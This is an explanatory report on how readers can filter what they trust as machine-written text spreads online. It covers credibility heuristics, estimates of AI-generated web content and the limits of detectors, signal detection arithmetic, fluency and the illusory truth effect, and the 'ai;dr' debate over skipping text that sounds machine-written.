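# Do readers need a quick filter for trust when much of what they read is machine-written?

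## The problem: too much text, too little time, and unknown authors

In 1971 the social scientist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Simon was writing about the design of organisations, and Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, quote his conclusion that people need "to allocate that attention efficiently" among more sources than they can follow. He also held, as Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018) notes, that the burden of information falls more on the people who consume it. Suppose a memo takes an hour to write and each of a hundred colleagues takes five minutes to read it. The reading takes more than eight hours in total. A language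 model, which is a program that generates text from a short instruction, can cut the writing to a minute, but the reading still takes as long as before.

Readers cope by using quick filters, which are rules a person applies in seconds, based on a few visible features of a text, to decide what to do with it. Someone scanning a page of search results uses one to decide whether to read an article at all. Someone who has just read that a medicine is safe in pregnancy may use one to decide whether to believe it. These decisions are separate, though people often confuse them. A journalist reads press releases all day without believing them, and most people trust their country's electrical safety standards without having read a page of them. Mistakes in deciding what to believe can also do more harm. A reader who skips a good article on pruning roses loses little, because there are dozens of others,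 but one who believes a wrong dosage may be hurt. A rule can therefore be too crude for deciding what to believe and still be good enough for deciding what to read.

### Why good prose used to be evidence

For a long time the text itself helped readers with both decisions, because competent prose took effort to write. The economist Michael Spence described the underlying logic in 1973, using job applicants as his example. An employer cannot see ability directly, and can infer something about it from a degree only if able people get degrees with less effort than others do, so that people who lack the ability find a degree not worth the effort. Economists call such a sign a costly signal, and it is informative only if it takes more effort for people who lack the quality in question.

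Clear, detailed writing used to be fairly good evidence that the writer knew the subject. A plumber could write a clear guide to boiler repair in an afternoon, but someone who knew nothing about boilers had to learn about them first or write something obviously shallow. Publishing was also expensive. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, cite an argument that trusting established sources and credentials works only while sources are few and the barriers to publication are high. The web lowered those barriers long before machines could produce fluent text, but people still had to do the work of writing.

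Language models remove most of that labour. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) puts the price of human-written content at hundreds of dollars. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites written mostly by language models, traced 18 such sites on recipes, home and lifestyle to a single advertising account. The sites carried more than 290,000 posts in total. At $200 each, human writers would have cost about $58 million, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying that much for such sites.

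Fluent prose has never proved that a writer knows the subject, since copywriters and confidence men have always written well and some experts write badly. But it becomes a weaker sign of expertise when people who don't know the subject can produce it as easily as experts can. Researchers have since measured this decline in job applicants' cover letters. Anything that still takes effort to produce, such as an original measurement or an interview with a person the reader can contact, keeps its value as a sign.

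### The shortcuts readers already use

Readers judge a text by more than its style. A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that uses little of the available information. It works on cues, which are features a reader can observe, such as style, source or a label, and takes as signs of something they can't observe, such as whether the author knew the subject. Metzger and Flanagin report that by 2003 researchers had identified more than 18 classes of cue that people used to judge websites, from the author's reputation to ease of navigation, though nobody weighs them all. In focus groups with 109 participants, Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, found that most people relied on others to make the judgement, although most scholars had assumed that people made it alone and with effort.

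UWE's *Concept Map*, a guide to the research literature, lists the shortcuts that those focus groups brought out:

- reputation: trusting a name one recognises
- endorsement: trusting what other people recommend or rate highly
- consistency: trusting what several sources repeat
- expectation violation: distrusting a page that is not as one expected it to be
- persuasive intent: distrusting a page that seems to be selling something.

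The professional look of the page also matters. Metzger and Flanagin describe research by Fogg and colleagues in which visual design was people's main consideration, ahead of anything about the content or the source.

Psychologists have usually explained such habits with dual-process models, which distinguish quick from careful processing. Readers consider many cues carefully when they have both the motive and the ability to do so, and otherwise rely on surface features or gut feeling. People therefore check more carefully before a medical decision than when they look up a band. The two kinds of processing can occur together, and respondents in a survey of 3,991 American adults reported using both. Careful checking seems to be rarer, though. In the studies that Metzger and Flanagin review, internet users said that they verified what they found only "rarely" to "occasionally", and that they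 used the methods that took the least effort when they did. Relying on shortcuts can still be reasonable, since a person with ten minutes and forty search results needs some way to choose among them, and the same review cites growing evidence that heuristics can work as well as more demanding methods.

Many of the cues date from a time when faking them took work. Clear writing, an absence of errors, an attractive design, a named author with qualifications and a recent date are among the factors that Metzger and Flanagin connect with credibility. Website builders now supply most of these on request, and a language model can invent the author. Each of the 18 sites above attributed every article to one fictitious person with a generated portrait and a bland biography. Domain names with a history can also be bought. He and Govindan found that CGS.org, once the address of the nonprofit Center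 for Governmental Studies, had later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Consistency across sites is also a less reliable cue, since a claim that appears on several sites with one owner has only one source, and shared advertising accounts were about twice as common among the mostly machine-written sites as among the rest (17.3% against 8.8%). It is harder to fake a reputation that the reader knows at first hand.

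### How much text is machine-written

The best-known estimates rest on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that captures a large part of the public web roughly once a month. For the Pew Research Center data essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a detection model that looks for statistical traces of machine writing in word choice and sentence structure. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. Among pages published since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the share was over a third. In the 2026 samples, around one in ten .com pages showed these signs, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

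Graphite, a digital marketing agency according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, found a much higher number, with about half of new articles primarily machine-written. It sampled 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl and ran each through three commercial detectors. The machine-written share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

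Academic estimates fall in between. Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), while He and Govindan classified whole sites.

| Study | What it counts | When a text counts as machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | detector score of 0.2 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 10% |
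| Bestvater and colleagues | the pages among these with a date after ChatGPT's release | the same | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | a model generated or edited the text | about 24% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites whose earliest sampled page dates from January to July 2026 | a model produced most of the site's prose | 20.9% |
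| Graphite | English articles and listicles from the first quarter of 2026 | a model produced or helped with most of the article | 49.9% |

Most of the spread comes from the second column. Any count of the whole archive includes the many pages written before chatbots existed. If the dated pages in the Pew sample were typical, its two figures would imply that somewhat over a quarter of the archive dates from after ChatGPT's release. But they may well not be typical, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology. The kind of page also matters. Graphite counts articles and leaves out the shop listings and contact forms that make up much of the web. Visokay and colleagues drop pages with little text, and they calculate that without this restriction the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages, which is closer to Pew's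 figure but still above it.

Studies define machine-written text differently. Pew's low threshold includes some AI-assisted text, which a person wrote with help from a model. The researchers He and Govindan tried to exclude such text, and their method rarely labeled human-written pages polished by a model as machine-written.

### What a detector can and cannot support

All these numbers depend on software that makes mistakes. Over a large collection, an analyst who knows the rates of the mistakes can allow for them. Let *p* be the true share of machine-written pages, *s* the share of machine-written pages that the detector flags, and *e* the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. The share of all pages flagged is then *f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*, and so

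*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram caught roughly 72.5% of machine-written English text and wrongly flagged roughly 4.5% of human text. If a detector with those rates flags 25% of a collection, the true share of machine-written text is about 30%, because the detector misses more machine-written pages than it wrongly flags human ones.

Visokay and colleagues apply a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors for English pages. They measured the rate of false alarms by running the detectors on crawls from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. The rate for Open Pangram was 4.5% on English pages but 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language, so a single correction for the whole web would have misled them. Their final estimate still depends on what they assume about the detectors in later years. It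 stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every full-data version of the model that let the detectors' accuracy shift once, at the start of 2022, and let the true share change over time. A version without the shift gave 27.7%, and one that held the true share constant gave 5.2%, but both fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, they let the rate of false alarms drift from crawl to crawl. The estimate then fell anywhere between 9% and 22%, and they could not tell from the data whether this version or the one with a single shift was correct. The figure of about 24% therefore holds only if the rate of false alarms changed just once. Both this study and Pew's find the lowest shares on .edu and .gov pages, but Visokay and colleagues put the share there at about 6% and Pew at 1%.

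Even so, a detector's verdict on a single page is unreliable. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and its commercial counterpart. The two gave the same verdict on 96% of pages, but most pages are human-written, and two detectors that label most pages "human" will often agree by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

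Detectors can also miss text from newer tools. The free one that He and Govindan used worked on sites they made with a commercial website builder in 2025. It missed all 67 sites they made with the same company's new builder in September 2026, and all of their test sites from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They therefore treat the shares they report as lower bounds. Pangram's paid detector correctly classified every page in a smaller test, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one. Graphite's paid detectors made few errors in its own tests, but those tests used articles from three models without human editing.

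### What gets published and what people see

The share of machine-written text among new articles is a poor guide to what readers encounter, since nobody reads a random sample of the web. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Only 14% of the articles there were machine-written, and only 7% of those in first place, compared with half of new articles. Part of this gap reflects the articles' age rather than filtering, because search results include articles from before ChatGPT. A better test in the same study compared one article of each kind for search terms that returned both, and the human-written article tended to rank higher. Some of that advantage may come from being published on older and better-known sites.

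In 2025, He and Govindan submitted 10,000 how-to queries to Bing. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. These sites ranked barely lower than the others (a median position of 12 against 11), and at least one appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries.

Chatbots that search the web cite a similar proportion of machine-written sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and about 16% of the sources cited were machine-written. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (2026) reports that in the summaries Google places above its results, machine-written documents are cited more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank.

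Readers who stay with large institutions meet much less machine-written or machine-edited text than those who follow search results wherever they lead. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. They found such text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group, which is full of small businesses and personal sites. These studies give no comparable figure for social media, because the crawler cannot reach most of it and the detectors need longer passages.

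### Four answers

People disagree about whether and how readers should filter what they read. Some skip whatever looks machine-written, a habit with its own dismissive tag, "ai;dr", while their critics reply that readers should judge a text only by its content. Others pay little attention to style and check who is responsible for a text, often by leaving the page to look up what others say about its source. A third group thinks that readers are already careful enough, and that doubting too much of what is true has become the greater danger. A fourth would leave the filtering to institutions, labels and software, arguing that individual readers lack the time and tools to do it well.

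## When a shortcut pays: the arithmetic of filtering

A filter can fail by letting a poor text through or by throwing out a good one. Each of the four answers leads to more failures of one kind and fewer of the other, so it helps to count them separately. Psychologists do this with signal detection theory, which grew out of research on the senses, such as studies of whether a listener can hear a faint tone in white noise.

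| | The reader passes the text | The reader rejects the text |
|---|---|---|
| Good text | hit | miss |
| Poor text | false alarm | correct rejection |

"Good" can mean worth reading or true, depending on the decision. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to headlines about COVID-19, where a false alarm means judging a false headline to be true.

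Two proportions describe how a filter performs: the share of good texts that pass, *h*, and the share of poor texts that pass, *f*. For someone who believes everything, both are 1. For someone who believes nothing, both are 0. These two people behave very differently, but neither can tell a good text from a poor one. Signal detection theory therefore separates discrimination, the ability to tell good from poor, from response bias, a general tendency to pass texts or to reject them. Puebla and colleagues calculate them as

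*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*) and *c* = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2,

where *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0. A *d′* of 0 means that the reader does no better than chance. A positive *c* means that she leans towards rejecting, and a negative one that she leans towards passing. If she passes 80% of good texts and 30% of poor ones, her *d′* is about 1.4 and her *c* about −0.16, a slight lean towards passing.

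A reader can become stricter without getting better at telling good texts from poor ones. Suppose she raises her standard so that only 10% of poor texts pass. If her *d′*, the measure of how well she tells the two apart, stays the same, only about 53% of good texts will pass.

Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how much harm each mistake does. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) combines signal detection with the economic idea of expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. By this reasoning, a reader should accept a text if the chance that it is good, multiplied by the harm of rejecting a good one, is greater than the chance that it is poor, multiplied by the harm of accepting a poor one. If both mistakes do roughly equal harm, as with advice on pruning roses, she should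 accept a text that is more likely good than poor. If believing a wrong dosage would do fifty times as much harm as doubting a right one, she should be more than 98% sure the dosage is right before she believes it.

How sure a reader can be that a text is good depends on the base rate, which is the share of good texts in the collection. The same promising cue leaves more doubt when good texts are rare, so the reader should then set a higher threshold for trusting a text.

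### A reader with more texts than time

Suppose a reader has far more texts than she can read and wants to find as many good ones as possible in the time she has. Reading a text takes *r* minutes, and a share *p* of the texts are good. If she reads at random, she finds *p*/*r* good texts a minute.

Now suppose she first checks each text for *t* minutes and reads only those that pass. For every text she checks, she finds *ph* good ones on average and spends *t* + *r*[*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*] minutes on checking and reading. The check pays if it gives her more good texts a minute than reading at random:

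*ph* / (*t* + *r*[*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]) > *p*/*r*.

This simplifies to

*t* < *r*(1 − *p*)(*h* − *f*).

A longer check is worth a reader's time when texts take long to read, many of them are poor, and good texts pass it much more often than poor ones.

Suppose a reader spends five minutes on each text and uses the filter described above, with *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3. She starts with 100 texts, of which 30 are good, and then someone adds 200 poor ones. These numbers are assumptions to keep the arithmetic simple and don't come from a real filter.

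| | 30 good texts in 100 | 30 good texts in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest check that pays | 1.75 minutes | 2.25 minutes |
| Good texts in ten readings, without the filter | 3 | 1 |
| Good texts in ten readings, with the filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |

The last two rows ignore the time that checking takes. Before the flood, 24 good and 21 poor texts pass the filter. Afterwards, the same 24 good texts pass, along with 81 poor ones. The filter has become more useful, since it now more than doubles the number of good texts she finds in ten readings, but she still finds fewer than she used to find without it.

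Checking adds little time if each check is quick. After the flood, she has to check about 29 texts to find ten that pass, which takes seven minutes at 15 seconds each, on top of 50 minutes of reading. At that speed, she would benefit from a stricter threshold. If she used the one that lets through 53% of good texts and 10% of poor ones, she would have to check about 70 texts to find ten that pass, but 3.7 of the ten would be good. She would then spend about 18 minutes in all for each good text, compared with 25 at the looser threshold.

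The calculation assumes that she reads every text to the end, which few people do. If she gives up on poor texts early, the derivation still holds, but *r* becomes the time she would spend on a poor text before giving up. If she gives up after a minute, the longest worthwhile check falls from 1.75 minutes to 21 seconds before the increase in machine-written text, and from 2.25 minutes to 27 seconds after it.

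If poor texts copy the cue until 80% of them pass, the same share as good texts, *h* − *f* is zero and any time she spends on checking is wasted. Most of the benefit also disappears if only the 200 new poor texts copy the cue and the 70 old ones stay as they were. Then 181 poor texts pass along with the 24 good ones, ten readings yield 1.2 good texts compared with 1 when reading at random, and no check longer than 35 seconds is worth making.

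The filter is also a bad idea for a reader who has time to read everything. She would lose 6 of the 30 good texts and save only time she didn't need. The same is true for a doctor looking for every report on a rare side effect, because one missed report may matter more than a week of dull reading. The rule counts only time, so it applies to deciding what to read. When deciding what to believe, the reader has to weigh the harm each of the two mistakes would do, as with the dosage.

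### Can ignoring information improve a judgement?

So far, this report has treated the filter as a compromise in which the reader accepts some mistakes because she lacks the time to avoid them. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, call this the accuracy-effort trade-off and argue that it doesn't always hold. They argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even when the extra information takes no effort to get or use.

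Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things ranks higher on something one can't observe. It has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of their validity.
2. Stop at the first cue that distinguishes the two things.
3. Choose the one that this cue favours, and ignore all other cues.

A cue's validity is the number of correct inferences it gives, divided by the number of cases in which it allows an inference. To judge which of two cities is larger, someone might first ask whether either has a football team in the top league. If only one does, they choose that city and stop looking. A reader choosing between two guides to boiler repair could first ask whether she recognises either publisher, and check the authors' qualifications only if that doesn't settle it.

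Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison across 20 data sets, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases more closely, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases.

To explain this, they split the error of any prediction method into parts:

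total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a method's results over many samples. Variance is how much its results change from one sample to the next. A flexible method has little bias, but with few examples to learn from, it fits random variation as well as real patterns, so its variance is high. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more bends they allowed a curve, the more closely it fit the 30 days, but curves with only a few bends best predicted the other days. Take-the-best ignores how the cues depend on one another, and when examples are scarce, this often reduces variance more than it increases bias.

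The rival research programme, heuristics and biases, began with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Their experiments showed people making quick judgements that broke laws of logic and probability. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that these researchers repeatedly said heuristics are sometimes good and sometimes bad, yet designed virtually every experiment to expose errors. Although this description comes from opponents, it shows that both camps think heuristics sometimes work and sometimes fail.

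The heuristics-and-biases tradition and Gigerenzer and Brighton use different standards for calling a judgement mistaken. In the heuristics-and-biases tradition, a judgement is biased if it departs from a norm such as a law of probability, and overcoming the bias should lead to better decisions. Gigerenzer and Brighton ask how often a rule gives the right answer in a particular environment, which they call ecological rationality. By their standard, a rule that fails in one environment may need replacing with another simple rule, and more careful thought may not help. The difference matters most for a reader with unlimited time. She should weigh every cue she can find if more effort always improves accuracy, but Gigerenzer and Brighton think she may judge better by ignoring some of them.

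Saving time is reason enough for a busy reader to use the filtering rule, so it doesn't depend on Gigerenzer and Brighton's stronger claim. They also show that the claim has limits. In an artificial environment with unrelated cues, take-the-best did worse than a version that allowed for dependencies between them. Puebla and colleagues had 634 people at Chilean universities judge 32 headlines, half of them while holding a five-digit number in mind. The extra load slowed people down but didn't make them accept more false headlines. This doesn't show that distracted judgement is as good as careful judgement, because people may have made up for the distraction by taking longer, which a reader in a hurry can't do.

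A more serious difficulty for readers is knowing which cues to use. Wallin and Gärdenfors, in *Smart people who make simple heuristics work*, point out that in the examples used to defend simple heuristics, mostly from statistics textbooks, somebody had already selected and ordered the cues. In real life people have to do this themselves, often without learning whether they chose well. Some may choose better than others, and intelligence may or may not help. A quick filter makes learning harder, because a reader notices when an article she trusted turns out to be bad but seldom finds out that one she skipped was good. And if she learned before late 2022 that clear prose marks a competent writer, her experience comes from an environment that has since changed.

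### Fluency as a test case

Psychologists have studied one such cue, fluency, for decades. Fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands something, and people tend to take it as a sign of truth. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes experiments that varied only how easy a statement was to read. People were more likely to judge a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text contrasted strongly with its background. They also found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly."

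This looks like a plain error, since the colour of the letters has no bearing on where Osorno is. Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is reasonable in the right environment. They consider statements that a person has met before, which are easier to process the second time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that such a statement is true, given that it feels fluent, is

*P*(true | fluent) = *P*(fluent | true)*P*(true) / [*P*(fluent | true)*P*(true) + *P*(fluent | false)*P*(false)].

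If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, the probability that a fluent statement is true equals *P*(true), the share of true statements among those the person has met. Fluent statements are then more often true than false as long as most of what she has met is true. In their worked example, 90 of 100 familiar statements are true, and she judges 60% of them true whether or not they are. She accepts 54 true statements and rejects 4 false ones, so 58 of her 100 judgements are right, compared with 50 if she tossed a coin. If only 10 of the 100 statements were true, she would be right 42 times.

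In signal detection terms this is an odd defence of fluency, because *h* and *f* are both 0.6 for the familiar statements, so fluency does not help her tell the true ones from the false. Her advantage comes entirely from a bias towards answering "true" when most of the statements are true. Judging everything true would have given her 90 right answers.

Fluency helps separate true statements from false ones once unfamiliar statements are included, as a calculation by a reviewer of the article shows. Suppose one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and that a third of true statements but only one in a thousand false ones feel fluent. A fluent statement then has a one in four chance of being true, which is below even odds but 250 times the base rate. Reber and Unkelbach also give a reason why people should encounter true statements more often. The Cheops pyramid has one height,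 but false figures for it can take any number of values, so people will encounter the true figure most often unless one particular false figure becomes widely repeated. That is more likely when a single owner can put the same claim on many sites.

Repetition makes people more inclined to believe a statement, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised judgements of truth by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements, which suggests that repetition makes people readier to call any statement true more than it changes their ability to tell true from false. The effect was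 smaller for headlines (0.17) than for trivia and similar statements (0.41). When participants had judged each statement's truth on first seeing it, the effect was only 0.10 and not clearly different from zero. Asking "is this true?" on first reading may therefore protect a reader, although Ye and colleagues note that the protection seems to fade after about two days.

It is less certain whether people adjust this habit to their surroundings. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* proposes that the intuitive leaning towards belief is an adaptation to places where information is usually accurate. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports an experiment with 4,947 participants in which repetition increased belief much less when most statements were false than when most were true. In the mostly false setting, most participants showed no illusory truth effect, and some believed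 repeated statements less.

Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between the share of true statements in a study and the size of the effect. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference about as large as the whole effect, in either direction, between a study with only false statements and one with only true ones. The studies they compared also differed in many other ways. The experiment compared the two settings directly, so it is better evidence that people can adapt. It doesn't show how quickly they adapt outside an experiment, where nobody controls the proportion of falsehoods.

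Fluency also doesn't help readers judge unfamiliar claims, which is when they most need help. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants, who found true statements easier to read than false ones only when they already knew which were true. When they didn't know, true statements felt no easier to read than false ones.

With machine-written text, the ease comes from polished wording as well as repetition. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people true summaries and fluent fabrications. With only the text to go on, participants rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. A study this small can't rule out a slight ability to tell them apart, but the result resembles the case in which poor texts have copied the cue.

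Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested what happens when text passes repeatedly between AI systems. They wrote ten versions of a short passage on artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same factual content but wording that ranged from very hedged ("speculative") to extremely assertive ("mathematical fact"). They gave each version to a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model did the same with the result, and so on 100 times, before a last step rewrote the text for a human reader. On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4.

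About 200 people then read a hedged and an assertive text, either both originals or both relayed versions. Average trust in the hedged text was 3.56 out of 7 for the original and 4.30 for the relayed version. For the assertive text it was 3.19 and 4.36. Credibility ratings were also higher for the relayed versions. The relays had added no evidence about sweeteners, so readers were responding to the wording. Their greater trust in the relayed assertive text may have been justified, since the original exaggerated and the relays toned it down. But the hedged text also became more trusted, even though it had lost its caution. Readers' willingness to use sweeteners did not increase in either case.

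In a separate test with a news story about library renovations, the relays cut the text from 195 words to about 50. People who read the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed version. Hedges and quotations were among the first things lost, typically within three relays. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the relayed texts lost substance while gaining surface appeal. But they measured trust on one text and recall on another, and readers of the shortened news story did rate it as less informative. The experiments also used a single model and far more relays than most articles go through, although most of the loss occurred within the first 20. Smoother text was not always more appealing either, since personal posts about changing jobs seemed less genuine after the relays.

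People can learn to distrust fluency. Reber and Unkelbach describe a training experiment in which all the easily legible statements were false and all the harder ones were true. Afterwards, participants were more likely to believe new statements that were hard to read. They even judged statements they had seen before less likely to be true. But they had trained on statements they knew to be true or false. Someone reading a polished article about an unfamiliar illness rarely finds out whether it was accurate. If she starts to treat polish as a warning, she will also distrust doctors who write well.

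## Skip what looks machine-written, or judge the text alone?

Some readers already stop reading when a text seems polished in a certain way. They call this "ai;dr" ("AI, didn't read"), after "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). Hugo (2026), in *Initialism*, posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the term to a Mastodon post of September 2024. Few people used it until February 2026. That month, a safety researcher left the AI company Anthropic with a long public letter, and a developer replied on Threads that it was "kinda ai;dr", as Furze (2026) recounts in *AI;DR*. Macquarie Dictionary's *Words to watch March 2026* (2026) included the term.

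People reply "tl;dr" to a text that would take too long to read, but those who reply "ai;dr" are, as Furze puts it, judging its provenance, meaning who or what produced it and how. They usually guess this from style, such as em dashes, tidy lists of three or the word "delve", which takes only seconds. Critics think provenance is irrelevant and that readers should judge the text itself.

### The case for skipping

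Landymore's *There’s a Grim New Expression* quotes a programmer who goes by Sid making the argument for skipping machine-written text: "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?"

Taken literally, this complaint is about fairness, and it is weak because a writer's effort does nothing for the reader by itself. Someone can spend a month on a bad article. Alberto, in *It's AI, so I Didn't Read*, says that Dostoevsky wrote some of his best stories in an afternoon, and nobody dismisses them for it. Effort matters as evidence that the writer understood the text. Oxide, a computer company that generally tells its staff not to write with language models, explains that readers assume a text took more work to write than to read. When they reach a difficult passage, they keep trying because they assume the writer understood it. If a model produced the passage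 and nobody read it closely, there may be nothing to understand.

Careful writers can no longer show how much work they did by writing fluent prose. Furze compares this problem to a 1990s experiment in which Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out well-known tunes. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the tunes, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. Like the tappers, writers who have spent hours correcting a model's output know something their readers don't, which is what went into the text.

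TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, gives a fuller argument. TsviBT thinks readers care mainly about the thinking behind the words. A person who asserts something stakes some of her reputation on it. Others can ask her what she meant and how sure she is, and adjust how much they trust her next time. They can also trace a claim back to its origin. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, it matters whether both heard it from Eve. Readers can't do any of this with an unsourced summary from a model. TsviBT would even rather read a muddled text by a person struggling to express an idea, because a reader may be able to work out what she meant.

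TsviBT also argues against ever posting a model's text as one's own. If the text contains surprising claims that the poster hasn't investigated, he doesn't know enough to post them. If he has investigated them, he can write something better himself. And if nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second step is doubtful, because a nurse may verify every line of a guide to storing insulin and still write poor English. Her readers would then be better off with the model's version.

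### The case for judging the text

People who defend machine-assisted writing judge a text by what the reader gets out of it. A correct explanation of why a boiler loses pressure is equally useful whoever wrote it. If a text is dull or confused, the reader can stop reading for that reason, without wondering where it came from.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave this view a slogan in a 2007 essay, "Argument Screens Off Authority". If a famous geologist and a teenager with a police record each assert something odd about rocks, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But once a reader has someone's full argument and can assess it, she gains little from knowing how eminent that person is. In symbols, the argument screens off the author's authority if

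*P*(true | argument, author) = *P*(true | argument).

Yudkowsky was writing about people, long before chatbots, and he added that in practice readers can never completely do without authority. An expert is more likely than an amateur to know of evidence against the claim, and the argument may leave out that evidence.

Critics of "ai;dr" also object that it is unfair to writers, because models learned their habits from human writing and many people share them. Furze points to the list of signs of machine writing that Wikipedia's editors maintain, with a warning that no sign on it proves anything. He also cites an analysis of 15 million biomedical abstracts, in which the word "delves" became much more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers estimated that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, but they cautioned against using such a pattern to conclude that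 a model wrote any single text. Furze adds that once readers have decided a model wrote something, the author can do little to win them back. Alberto concedes that a human text that passes for a machine's probably doesn't deserve the reader's time. That may be true of an empty text, but it is unfair to a careful biologist who uses the word "delve".

Skipping whatever sounds machine-written is especially hard on people writing in a second language. Moderators of the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, recommend that such writers either have a model point out their grammatical mistakes or have it redraft the post and disclose this at the top. Awkward English may put readers off, but readers who skip whatever sounds like a model will also skip a fluent redraft.

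The two sides therefore disagree about several things at once.

| | Skip what looks machine-written | Judge the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| What readers want | a person's thinking, and someone to answer for it | a true or useful idea |
| What machine style indicates | perhaps nobody did the work | a model helped with the wording |
| The cost of judging on the merits | too high when there is so much text | low, since a reader can stop at any point |
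| Assisted text as a guide to its author's views | poor, because the wording is someone else's | good, if the author read and approved it |

### When the words are enough

TsviBT denies that text screens off thought, while Yudkowsky's slogan suggests that it often does. Both can be right, because texts differ in how much of their own evidence they contain. A commenter on TsviBT's essay gives two extreme examples. One is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. A number whose sequence came back to where it started without passing through 1 would refute this, whoever or whatever had found it. The other example is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses,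 from interviews with Vietnam War veterans in nursing homes. If a model made these up, they are worthless as evidence, even if no reader can tell.

When someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step, so the reader doesn't have to trust the writer's skill or honesty. The reader still has to trust the checking program and confirm that the theorem in the code matches the one described in English.

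The reader of a first-hand report has to rely on whoever wrote it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a hotel has bedbugs, and then reads a review by a guest who found some. If real guests are 20 times as likely to write such a review when there are bedbugs as when there are none, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of about 83%. But suppose someone who had never stayed there asked a model for a bad review. The text could be identical, but it would be just as likely if the hotel had no bedbugs, so the probability should stay at 20%. *P*(true | text, author) and *P*(true | text) are very different here, and a reader who refuses to consider the author ignores most of her evidence.

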